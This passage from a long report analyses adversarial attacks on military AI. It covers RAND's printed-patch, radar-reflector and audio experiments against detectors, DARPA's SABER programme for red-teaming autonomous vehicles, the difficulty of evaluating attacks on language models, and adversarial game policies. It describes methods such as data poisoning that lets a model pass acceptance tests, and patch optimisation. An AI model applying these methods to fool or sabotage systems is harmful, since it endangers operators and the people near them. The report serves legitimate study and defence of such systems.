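The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department, received "some of those tools and capabilities", in Turek's words. DefenseScoop notes that the office could adapt them to military needs, and that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for the following year, as the work was ending. HEART, a selection of ART's tools, is now part of the office's software for testing AI. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* teaches a fictional analyst to attack a drone's object detector and then defend it, and the first defence she tries is JPEG compression. That is a reasonable first lesson, provided she then attacks the detector with the compression in place.

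None of this showed what an enemy could do to a fielded machine. In a March 2025 briefing for SABER, the successor programme on attacking complete systems, DARPA (2025) stated that nobody had yet practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings.

### Why newer models are harder to defend and to test

Attacks on small pictures are easy to define because researchers agree on the limit and the correct label, and a computer can count the errors. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on large language models no longer offer these advantages. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on masked gradients and adaptive attacks, so they know how long even the easier problem has gone unsolved.

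An attacker can send a language model any text, and no number like 8/255 limits the changes. A successful attack is also hard to define, because whether an answer is harmful depends on context and on who is judging. Testers often leave that judgement to another model, which makes mistakes. Without an agreed limit or loss, defenders cannot easily write down the inner maximum of the training objective.

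Robustness has also become harder to measure with language models. Text consists of discrete words, so an attack cannot follow a gradient in small steps as PGD does with pixel values, and automatic attacks on language models are much weaker than those on image classifiers. Patient people often succeed where these attacks fail, so an equivalent of AutoAttack would overstate the robustness of the models it tested. Many of the most capable models are also closed, and their makers change them without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test a few months later.

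Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of such work may bring little progress, and suggest that researchers keep working on some smaller, well-defined problems where they can tell whether a defence works. The outlook may be better in practice for a company, which can watch for attacks on its own service, block users and add filters around the model, none of which the CIFAR-10 contest allows. An armed force has fewer of these options, because it cannot block an enemy as a company blocks a user, and a recogniser aboard an aircraft may be out of contact with anyone who could intervene. As these recognisers come to resemble general models that take in both pictures and text, testers can rely less on the methods that made the CIFAR-10 figures precise.

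## Printed patches against aerial surveillance: the RAND drone experiment

GARD's testers worked with photographs and simulated streets. A team at the RAND Corporation put printed patches on a Jeep in the Californian desert and filmed it from a drone.

The flights were part of a wider study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in which Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined US forces searching for one valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic. People could watch only a small part of the recordings, so software searches them and people check what it reports. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an enemy who wants the software to miss the vehicle has to change something physical, such as paint or reflectors, because an intruder who could alter pictures inside a US network could do worse things there. They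 left out decoys, partly because their sponsor preferred a study of hiding.

### How much the attacker has to know

The first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model. The target was a small network that classified 73 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the attack used the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker without the target model had to develop the attack on a substitute.

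| What the attacker has | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with all its weights | 8% |
| Its design and its training data | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even with complete secrecy, the model did little better under attack than guessing among the ten classes, which gives 10 per cent accuracy. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its models and training data, though they concede in an endnote that the attacker's advantage was minor here. They also suspect that testing on CIFAR-10 overstates how well an attacker can do without inside knowledge, because its pictures are so alike that his substitute model will closely resemble the target. When they blurred his training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 per cent. This attacker could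 also change every pixel in an image, which is not possible with paint.

Two defences performed poorly or were only partly tested. In the first, the defender splits the training data, builds several models and switches to a new one if an enemy steals the model in use. Each model therefore learns from less data, and three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10 to 12 per cent under black-box attack, compared with 18 per cent for the single model. In the second, the defender scrambles the pixels before the network receives them. This weakened the attacks but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 20 per cent. Nobody tested it against an attacker who had learned how the scrambling worked, and defences that have not been tested this way have a poor record.

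### The Jeep in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that a hired photographer shot 22 aerial videos of a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in Kern County, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). Bright sun put glare on the bodywork, the wheels threw up dust, and trees hid parts of the vehicle.

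The team attacked versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, that it had trained further on satellite pictures, aerial photographs of cars, or drone pictures of a Humvee. None of these versions suited the site perfectly, which Hartnett and colleagues thought realistic because they expect many users to run detectors in places unlike those in the training data.

The team designed each patch by inserting a pattern into a picture with a random rotation, size, position and brightness, then adjusting the pattern to increase the detector's error. They repeated this over many pictures so that the pattern wouldn't depend on any one view. When they digitally inserted the finished patches into pictures from the detectors' training collections, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors in the main report.

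In the desert, the patches did much less. Without them, every detector located the Jeep in most frames, although the one trained on satellite pictures often called it a building. At about 100 feet, the patches made the detectors report two objects where there was one Jeep, but an operator would still know that something was there. Above roughly 100 feet, this effect disappeared.

The technical paper calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", while the main report describes some effect at low altitude. The report supports this with sample frames and an approximate height instead of detection rates, and Hartnett and colleagues admit that some of their evaluations were qualitative and that they did not systematically explore the possible conditions. The 100-foot limit is therefore a rough observation about one camera and one set of patches.

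### Why the pattern fades

A camera pixel records the average colour of a patch of ground, and the patch of ground grows with height. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express the loss of detail as

ρ = R × g / s

where R is the number of cells across the printed pattern, s is its width in metres, g is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and ρ is the number of printed cells that fall across one pixel. A pattern 256 cells and 2 metres wide, seen by their simulated camera from about 40 metres (g = 0.056), gives a ρ of about 7. Each pixel then averages some fifty cells, and any detail finer than that is gone.

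With the same camera, a roof poster of 1.19 by 0.84 metres would cover about 28 by 20 pixels from 100 feet, but only about 7 by 5 from 400 feet, and 35 pixels can show very little of a pattern. An oblique view reduces the detail further, because a roof seen from 70 degrees off the vertical appears about a third as deep. The enemy can't control this angle because it doesn't choose where the drone flies.

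Shrestha and colleagues measured a real printer and found its colours 46 per cent less vivid than the design software had assumed. Yet when they restricted the software to printable colours, the patches became more effective against three of the six segmentation models trained for the task, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. The patches became less effective against some other models.

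A larger handicap is that one patch has to work for every view. On 24 test pictures, patches designed separately for each picture defeated a white-box segmentation model every time. A single patch for all vehicles and views succeeded on 58 per cent of the pictures when it could use any colours, and on 42 per cent when it had to be printable. All the patches were inserted digitally. An enemy can't repaint a lorry between frames, so one striking picture of a successful patch may greatly exaggerate how well a fixed pattern would work.

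Zhang and colleagues conclude from their flights that patches against real surveillance aircraft, which may watch from 250 kilometres away, would have to be at least the size of football fields. This assumes that detail shrinks with distance as it did for the drone, but a surveillance aircraft carries a much longer lens. A camera with enough pixels on a vehicle to recognise it would also have many on a patch covering the roof. A stronger argument against such patches is that the enemy rarely knows the distance, lens or angle in advance. The defender can exploit this by enlarging and shrinking each picture and combining the detections, since a pattern that works at one size will probably fail at another.

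### One glimpse every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also have an argument that allows the enemy a nearly perfect patch. Suppose it hides a moving vehicle in 99 frames out of 100. At 30 frames a second the detector still finds the vehicle, on average, once every

1 / (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds

which they consider enough for a clever program to follow it. An endnote gives the condition: errors must be uncorrelated, so that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely.

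Errors in video are unlikely to be independent from frame to frame. Neighbouring frames share the same sun, angle and distance, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. Suppose that conditions change every five seconds, and that the patch works throughout 99 of every 100 such stretches and fails throughout the other. It still hides the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames, and the detector still finds the vehicle 18 times a minute on average, but the detections come in bursts of 150 that are more than eight minutes apart on average. The vehicle could then stay hidden long enough to cross a town, whereas with independent errors it would have only a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of staying hidden for ten seconds.

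Correlation can also work against the enemy, because 150 detections in a row make an excellent track, while a program may dismiss a single detection as a false alarm. Even detections at regular intervals need interpreting, because a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres in 3.3 seconds. That gap is no problem on an empty desert road but could be a serious one in traffic.

Tracking software makes hiding harder because it keeps following an object through short gaps in detection. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), which deals with self-driving cars, gives an example in which an attacker must suppress 60 consecutive detections, or two seconds of video, to be sure the tracker loses an object. The paper's own attack targets the tracker instead and can succeed after altering as few as three frames. A defender who relies on a tracker therefore has to test it as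 well as the detector.

RAND's figure of 3.3 seconds is best read as an illustration. The conclusion about the Jeep's patches doesn't depend on that figure, because the patches fell far short of 99 per cent.

### Roof posters at 40 and 60 metres

The attack was more successful in an Australian trial. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches on coated paper, laid them on car roofs and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working.

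Du and colleagues divided the detector's average confidence that a car was present with the patch by its average confidence without it. For roof patches, this ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 in the street. In the car park, it was 0.21 for a blue car, 0.51 for a grey one and 0.75 for a white one. Patterned strips on the ground around a car gave ratios of 0.43 and 0.75.

The field results that Woo and Lee (2026) report in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* should not count as a second trial. Their table cites Du and colleagues, and its two heights, eleven scores and numbers of video frames are identical to the earlier ones. Their digital results do differ from the earlier paper's. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, ground strips lowered confidence by 86 per cent and roof patches by 73 per cent, but in the field roof patches lowered it more. Woo and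 Lee suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

Several differences help to explain why Du and colleagues succeeded where RAND did not. Their detector was YOLOv3, a different design from RAND's. Their roof patch was the 1.19 by 0.84 metre poster used in the pixel calculation above, and their cameras may well have captured it in more detail than RAND's cameras captured its patches. Above all, they designed the patches on 500 to 780 photographs of the street or car park where they would use them. RAND designed its patches on existing collections of pictures. One collection showed a Humvee in the Californian desert, but conditions on the day of the flights still differed noticeably from those in the pictures. An army could design patches this way for vehicles hidden at its own depot, but not for vehicles on the move.

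The choice of measure also matters, because a patch can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the vehicle. If a detector reports anything above 0.5, a car that scored 0.9 before the attack and keeps three quarters of its confidence is still reported, at 0.67. A car that keeps a fifth scores 0.18 and is missed, unless the defender lowers the threshold and accepts more false alarms. Measures of confidence and of detection accuracy can also rank patches differently. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a roof patch trained with simulated weather lowered confidence by 54 per cent, against 73 per cent for one trained without it, but it reduced the detector's mean average precision further, from 56 per cent to 4 instead of 6. Du and colleagues also counted the frames in which the detector still found each car, and this also varied from car to car.

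Their field evidence comes from three cars. The car-park video with patches lasts about 43 seconds, and its 1,084 frames amount to far fewer than 1,084 separate tests because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. Shrestha and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the number of vehicles for this reason. They also put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, photographed them from proportionately short distances, and recorded no successful attack. They could conclude only that the true success rate was probably below 13.3 per cent, which does not rule out the 12.1 per cent they had measured in simulation.

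The trials show that a printed patch can hide a car from a known detector at a rehearsed location, but they give much less reason to expect one to work against an unknown detector on a moving aircraft.

### Radar reflectors and retraining

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radar echoes collected along an aircraft's path. It works at night and through vegetation, but only trained people can read the pictures well, so automating the task is attractive. An enemy cannot fool the radar with colours but can buy corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send the beam straight back and appear as bright spots. A reflector one foot wide returns as much energy as an object of 500 square metres.

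Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors in radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle. Their detector's mean average precision was 57 per cent without reflectors and 32 per cent with one at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The team then retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, and its score on such vehicles rose to 56 per cent.

This is a simple form of adversarial hardening. The detector learned to withstand one fixed attack, rather than the worst an attacker could find, as in the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. The experiment stopped after one round, with no new attack on the retrained detector. Zhang and colleagues expect that large enough reflectors could hide a scene completely from both people and software, though the reflectors would also reveal that something was there.

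Defenders also have to notice the attack before they can retrain the model, and a successful hiding attack gives them no sign of it. In their outline, developing a countermeasure takes days or weeks and distributing new software takes hours, but the time to discovery depends on spot checks and luck. An attack that works only once may be enough for an enemy who needs to hide a launcher for one night.

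### Disguised voices

In the radio experiment, the software identified the speaker correctly in an average of 82 per cent of Mandarin recordings. An adversarial attack that added static too faint for a listener to notice reduced this accuracy to 70 per cent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate by a tenth, which people also could not hear, reduced it to 32 per cent. Making the recording quieter reduced it to 75 per cent.

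This is RAND's only direct comparison of adversarial and ordinary methods, and the ordinary ones mostly worked better. The comparison was a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to defeat transcription, not speaker recognition. It was very effective against transcription, where it changed "we plan on retreating" to "continue forward", but it failed when transmitted by radio and required full knowledge of the model. However, it was much harder to detect than the cruder methods, which left clear statistical traces. Zhang and colleagues were more worried about attacks on audio than on images, and cited a newer black-box attack that succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time through the air, though only in quiet laboratories.

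### Combining the sensors

A patch that fools a camera has no effect on radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several kinds of sensor. They did not build or attack such a system. How much fusion helps depends on how the system combines the evidence, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each detect the vehicle 80 per cent of the time, independently. A majority vote, which requires detections from any two of them, succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If a patch blinds the camera completely, both remaining sensors must detect the vehicle, and the success rate falls to 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), worse than either sensor alone. A system that accepts a report from any one sensor would still find the vehicle 96 per cent of the time, but it would also pass on every sensor's false alarms, which decoys are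 designed to cause. The sensors will not always fail independently, because an enemy might hide from one while jamming or hacking another, the kind of combined attack that the SABER programme studies.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of careless sensor fusion with a road accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. By RAND's account, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Zhang and colleagues prefer a system that keeps a lasting record of each object and adds every new detection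 of the object to that record, whatever label the detection carries.

### Tyres, decoys and the cheaper attack

RAND's broadest claim is that an enemy often has cheaper, more practical and more effective ways to hide than an adversarial attack. Some evidence on these methods comes from the war in Ukraine, but its quality varies.

Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers took them for crude protection against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said publicly that tyres break up an aircraft's outline and confuse software that compares a camera's view with stored pictures of the target. Both explanations are outside interpretations, and neither the pictures nor Moore's remarks show that any missile missed because of the tyres.

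The best-known figure for decoys comes from Ukrainian officials, who told the Washington Post in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had an interest in the story being believed. If the figure is right, the missiles cost many times more than the copies. But the account concerns targets seen on drone video and doesn't establish that the copies fooled any automatic recogniser.

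Better-controlled evidence comes from experiments that include an ordinary object of the same size as the patch. Against four object detectors, the digital patches of Shrestha and colleagues succeeded in 3 to 7 per cent of cases, and an unoptimised design of the same size in 1 to 5 per cent. Optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points. Against one segmentation model, however, the optimised patches succeeded in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the unoptimised design. In the digital tests of Du and colleagues, random patterns alone lowered confidence by 51 per cent in the car park, compared with 88 per cent for optimised patches. Their field trial had no cars with random posters, so nobody knows how much of the effect there came simply from covering the roof.

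In RAND's scenario, people check only what the software has reported, so a vehicle that the software misses never reaches them. The common objection that a person would spot such a garish patch at once therefore carries less weight. Ordinary camouflage keeps its advantage when people look at the pictures directly, or when the enemy doesn't know which software he faces. Decoys instead trigger false reports that use up the checkers' time, although each decoy the checkers recognise becomes a training example for the next version of the software.

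RAND's claim is probably right when an unfamiliar system watches a moving vehicle from far away. It is less certain for fixed sites and known detectors, and RAND did not test decoys. Hartnett and colleagues were right that a worthwhile patch should outperform print-outs of other objects or textures. A fair trial would fly the same drone over the same Jeep with a patch, with a plain poster and under a camouflage net, and then over a dummy.

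## Red-teaming autonomous vehicles in the field: the SABER programme

RAND's patches only had to fool a detector, and no machine acted on the detector's output. In an autonomous vehicle, software combines readings from several sensors into a map, and a planner chooses a path across it. A recognition error may therefore have no effect on the vehicle's path, or it may send the vehicle off the road. In March 2025 DARPA invited proposals for attacking complete ground vehicles and drones outdoors. The call, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes this work as operational AI red-teaming.

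### Laboratory attacks and battlefield risk

In most earlier research, the attacker had complete control over the model's input and full knowledge of its weights. On a battlefield, the attacker must first gain access, and the light, weather, distance and viewing angle change as both sides move. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can do, and considers it an open question how close real attacks come to that bound. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's public page, describes the security risks of fielded systems as "largely unknown".

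The upper bound applies only to individual attacks, which can hardly work better in dust and glare than on a screen. Few researchers had studied combinations of attacks. In DARPA's news release *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said the agency had not fully explored them.

Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, went further in his briefing to bidders, saying that operational AI red-teaming did not exist. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) compares AI security testing with the Pentagon's cybersecurity testing, which has six phases and ends with a full adversarial assessment. For AI security, Bastian found only rough versions of the first three phases. There were no suitable tools, attack procedures or testing ground, and no guidelines for accrediting a red team.

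According to Cooper (2024), in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*, Australian scientists simulated electronic-warfare, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic ground vehicles in South Australia in late 2023. A Pentagon official called the trial rigorous red-teaming. But Cooper reports no measurements, and such attacks would also disrupt a vehicle with no learned model, so the trial does not establish how much risk the learned parts add.

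### Attackers, targets and rules

SABER has three technical teams. Contractors develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines everyone's work into a shared toolkit. Other government research programmes supply existing vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' help and measures the results.

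The attackers may use four kinds of means:

- physical means, which change the surroundings, for example with printed patterns
- adversarial AI, which calculates inputs that mislead a model
- cyber means, which reach the computers, databases and networks around the model
- electronic warfare, which uses emissions such as radio waves to disturb the sensors

Every attack has to work through the AI. The red team may break into a computer and alter a model's weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. DARPA set this rule to keep the exercises focused on the weaknesses that ordinary cyber tests miss. An enemy need not follow it, so a vehicle that does well in SABER may still be easy to stop with attacks that bypass the AI.

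SABER separates roles less strictly than GARD, where the teams building defences could not also build the testbed. SABER's government team designs the exercises, joins in the attacks and judges how well they worked. A vehicle's speed is hard to misreport, but the results also depend on someone's choice of route and of which runs to count.

### Two exercises, eight experiments

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In month one the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. The table combines details from the call and from Bastian's briefing.

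| | Ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross open terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Lower the mission success rate |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, laser scanner, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal imaging |
| Movement | Predictable paths | Approach from any direction |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

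The ground vehicle has more sensors to fool than the drone, but the red team can guess where it will drive. The drone's angle of approach is unpredictable, which is one reason printed patches are unreliable from the air. Bastian expects attack methods that cover both machines to carry over to new ones. Two machines are a small sample for that conclusion, and they differ in several ways. If a method worked on the vehicle and failed on the drone, the exercises alone would not show whether the sensors, the movement or the lighting made the difference.

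The ground vehicle probably comes from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme on off-road driving. A bidder assumes so in a question in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and DARPA does not correct the assumption in its answer. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) explains that RACER's software can drive any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, without GPS or a prepared map. This makes testing more important, since a weakness in the shared software could affect every type of vehicle that runs it.

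Bastian told SIGNAL Media, for *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that the Army needs thorough red-teaming of such vehicles before it deploys them at full scale. SABER's contracts run until 2028, but people who tested a pack of four RACER vehicles at Fort Knox already thought them ready for use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. In that test, the vehicles moved and detected simulated enemies by themselves, and a person approved any shot.

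### What the attackers know

According to the call, the red team will get no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before the attack. DARPA's answers to bidders are less strict. They say the team will get general information about each system, and that the exercises will try several levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and hidden-box, which seems to mean that the attacker cannot even query the model. The two documents are consistent if the team starts with nothing and the organisers give it more access in some runs to see what difference it makes.

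That comparison could be among SABER's most useful results. In RAND's experiment on small images, secrecy protected the model very little. The result might be different for a moving vehicle with five kinds of sensor. Knowing this would help the Pentagon decide how much effort to spend on guarding weights and training data.

### From access to effect

DARPA calls the steps in an attack an AI kill chain, after the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Generally, the attacker learns about the system, reaches a part of it that he can influence, introduces a change, and relies on the model's error to alter what the machine does. Laboratory studies usually begin at the third step, introducing the change.

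The attack chain can start far from the model. Bastian identifies eight points where an attacker might interfere, from the scenery a model will later learn from, through the sensors, data links and training databases, to the model in service. At one of these points, the attacker only probes the model for information to prepare a later attack. Combining methods helps here, because a cyber intrusion that copies the model's weights lets the attacker design a white-box attack instead of a black-box one.

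DARPA gives the example of data poisoning, in which an intruder who can alter the retraining data might produce a model that performs badly in one kind of environment but still does well on test ranges. Such a model would pass the usual acceptance tests. The attack works only if the defenders train on the altered data. When a bidder asked whether the exercises would guarantee that they did, DARPA answered that the exercises would test poisoned data but gave no guarantee.

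An attack with many steps is fragile because every step must work. If an attack needs four steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Defenders who halve the chance of any one step halve the total, to about 20 per cent, and they can do this without changing the model. The attacker can respond by preparing a second route. Two independent routes, each with a 41 per cent chance of success, give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. Real routes often share a step, such as using the same stolen password, in which case the second adds less.

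When the shared toolkit generates an attack, it must account for how the attack will be delivered. A pattern designed on a screen must still work when printed and seen in sunlight, and a change to a sensor's signal must still work after any later processing. Bastian hopes that a software agent will eventually recommend techniques once testers describe the system to it.

### The score and what it rewards

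DARPA will judge the programme by a number called the AI Red Team Effectiveness Metric:

ARTE = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour averages 18 under attack, P is 0.9. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ set how much each quantity matters and add up to one. The attackers want all three quantities to be low, which makes the score high.

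DARPA wants the score to rise above the month-one baseline by 10 per cent in month three, 20 per cent in month six and 40 per cent in month nine. This table illustrates those targets using invented attacks and equal values for the three weights.

| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| Much more damaging, a little faster and cheaper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
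| No more damaging, but twice as fast and half the cost | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.00 |
| Stops the vehicle, at the baseline's time and cost | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.50 |
| No attack at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

Both attacks that score 2.00 meet the 40 per cent target exactly. One slows the vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 10, and the other only to 18. The red team can therefore meet its final target without doing any more damage than it did in the first month. Nobody would enter the last row as an attack, but it shows how strongly equal weights favour low cost over effect.

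Other weights largely fix this problem. If P has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the baseline scores 1.19 and stopping the vehicle scores 8.33. Making the baseline attack free and instant would then raise its score by only 17 per cent, so the team could not reach the target without doing more damage. The call leaves the weights open so that they can suit the operational setting, and allows them to change between the two exercises. DARPA will decide how to scale time and cost only after seeing the baseline results. Readers could conclude very little from a reported 40 per cent rise in the score without the weights and the three separate figures.

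ARTE measures how efficiently a red team turns time and money into lost performance. Time and cost matter because an attack that a few soldiers can prepare in a day is a more likely danger than an equally harmful one that takes a laboratory three months. DARPA says that it also wants the metric to bring out a range of workable compromises. ARTE is a measure of the attackers, and it does not give the chance that an enemy would succeed or a level of safety that a buyer could demand.

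Bastian suggests the inverse of the score as a proxy for security risk, but a more dangerous attack raises the score and so lowers its inverse. His chart for the drone exercise contains a similar mistake. It lists the mission failure rate as the measure under attack, and if testers divided that by the normal success rate, P would rise as the attack got worse. The definition in the call avoids this problem by using the same measure of performance in the numerator and denominator.

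An average can also hide differences between runs. A P of 0.9 could mean that every run was a tenth slower, or that one run in ten never started moving. This difference may matter little when delivering rations, but it matters when evacuating casualties, one of the jobs Bastian has in mind for autonomous machines.

A rising score would also only weakly support the programme's hypothesis that a red team with the new tools assesses systems better than a team without them. By month nine the attackers will have spent four separate weeks with the same vehicle, and they would probably have improved even with the old tools. Comparing them with an equally experienced team limited to the old tools would separate the effect of the new tools from the effect of practice, but the published plan does not include such a team.

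The plan also does not cover fixing the weaknesses the red team finds, so SABER includes adversarial testing but not adversarial training. When asked about defence, DARPA replied that it was not of interest for SABER, although the red team will pass on what it learns to the vehicles' owners. If the owners fixed each weakness between experiments, the red team's score would tend to fall and the programme would look less successful.

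### Contracts and results so far

Lockheed Martin has a contract worth up to $4.7 million (HigherGov, *HR001126CE029*, 2026), and BAE Systems has one worth up to $3.9 million (HigherGov, *HR001126CE030*, 2026). Both run from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, and HigherGov lists 51 bids for each. In May 2026 the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques with Scientific Systems Company (Kitware, 2026). The three awards total up to about $12.6 million. More may follow, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) noted in March.

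DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE's costs instead of fixing a price. The official notice, in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), cites "significant research uncertainties" and little or no past data from which to estimate the effort. This wording is standard for DARPA research, but it fits a field in which hardly anyone has done the work before.

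No results from either exercise appear to be public as of early October 2026, so the idea that a combined attack can defeat a modern autonomous vehicle in the field remains, publicly, a hypothesis. If the programme's months count from 1 February, the ground exercise began in June and runs until February 2027, and its first two experiments should have taken place in June and August. The schedule may have slipped, because DARPA originally planned to start in November 2025 and Kitware announced its contract three months after the others began.

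### When the red team fails

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, though not that an enemy would find it. A failed attack is harder to interpret because it could have failed at any step in the chain. If the red team never got into the training database, its failure is evidence about the database's security, but the model's resistance to poisoned data remains untested. White-box runs help because the organisers can give the team what it failed to obtain and let it continue.

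The small number of runs also limits what testers can conclude. Suppose the team completes 20 runs of one attack in a week and the attack fails every time. Even if the runs were independent, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). Runs over the same ground in the same weather would provide less evidence than independent runs.

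DARPA's rules also exclude attack techniques classified above SECRET, the middle of the three main American classification levels. A hostile state's best methods may well resemble those the United States guards most closely, so a vehicle could survive all eight experiments without facing attacks of that kind.

A red team's failure is still informative if the team reports how long it worked, what access it had, which routes it tried and where each one stopped. The organisers could also plant a weakness and see whether the red team finds it, much as evaluators of image defences can check their attacks on a model with a known flaw. If the team misses the planted weakness, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

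### Checking secret results

Anyone who attends an exercise needs at least a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve every publication in advance. These restrictions are justified because if a report detailed how to stop a vehicle that soldiers were about to use, an enemy could exploit the weakness before developers fixed the vehicle's learned model.

Independent researchers exposed many of the weak defences for image recognisers, and GARD released its tools to encourage such checks. Outsiders cannot repeat SABER's work, so they will not be able to tell whether an attack failed because the vehicle was robust or because the attack was badly set up. If SABER reports nothing, they may not even be able to tell whether the programme was delayed, its attacks worked poorly or they worked alarmingly well.

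DARPA could publish some details at little risk, such as the weights, the scaling of time and cost, the number of runs and the levels of access it tried. The values of P are more sensitive. An enemy who learns that an unnamed attack halves a vehicle's speed knows that it is worth spending money to find it. The realistic way to check those figures is to give them to a second group with security clearances and no stake in the programme's success. SIGNAL Media reports that the Pentagon's operational test office and the National Security Agency are already partners in SABER. They therefore have access to the material but are not complete outsiders.

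## Trained opponents against a learned strategy: the KataGo experiments

Games are a convenient test for agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions in response to what others do. A player in a game can only make legal moves, unlike a SABER red team, which can print patterns, jam sensors or break into a database. So if a strong program loses to a weak player, the fault is in the strategy it has learned. The tester also needs no special metric, because the rules decide who won.

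### Robots that won by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that play simple sports. Other researchers had trained these robots by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against each other and against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. A normally trained blocker won 47 per cent of the time. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial blocker that won 86 per cent of the time. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

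The adversary's wins depended on the runner seeing it. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, although it lost to the normal blocker in 78 per cent. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, because a blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1 per cent of games. The attack did not always work. In sumo wrestling, where a fall loses the match, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of matches, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal wrestlers. It also did badly against four-legged robots, perhaps because it had fewer joints to form a confusing pose.

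Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores and less than 3 per cent of the practice that the victim, the agent under attack, had received. The attack was cheap partly because the victim was a frozen model, which Gleave and colleagues consider realistic for safety-critical systems. For the attacker, a frozen opponent is just part of the environment:

P(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of [ π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b) ]

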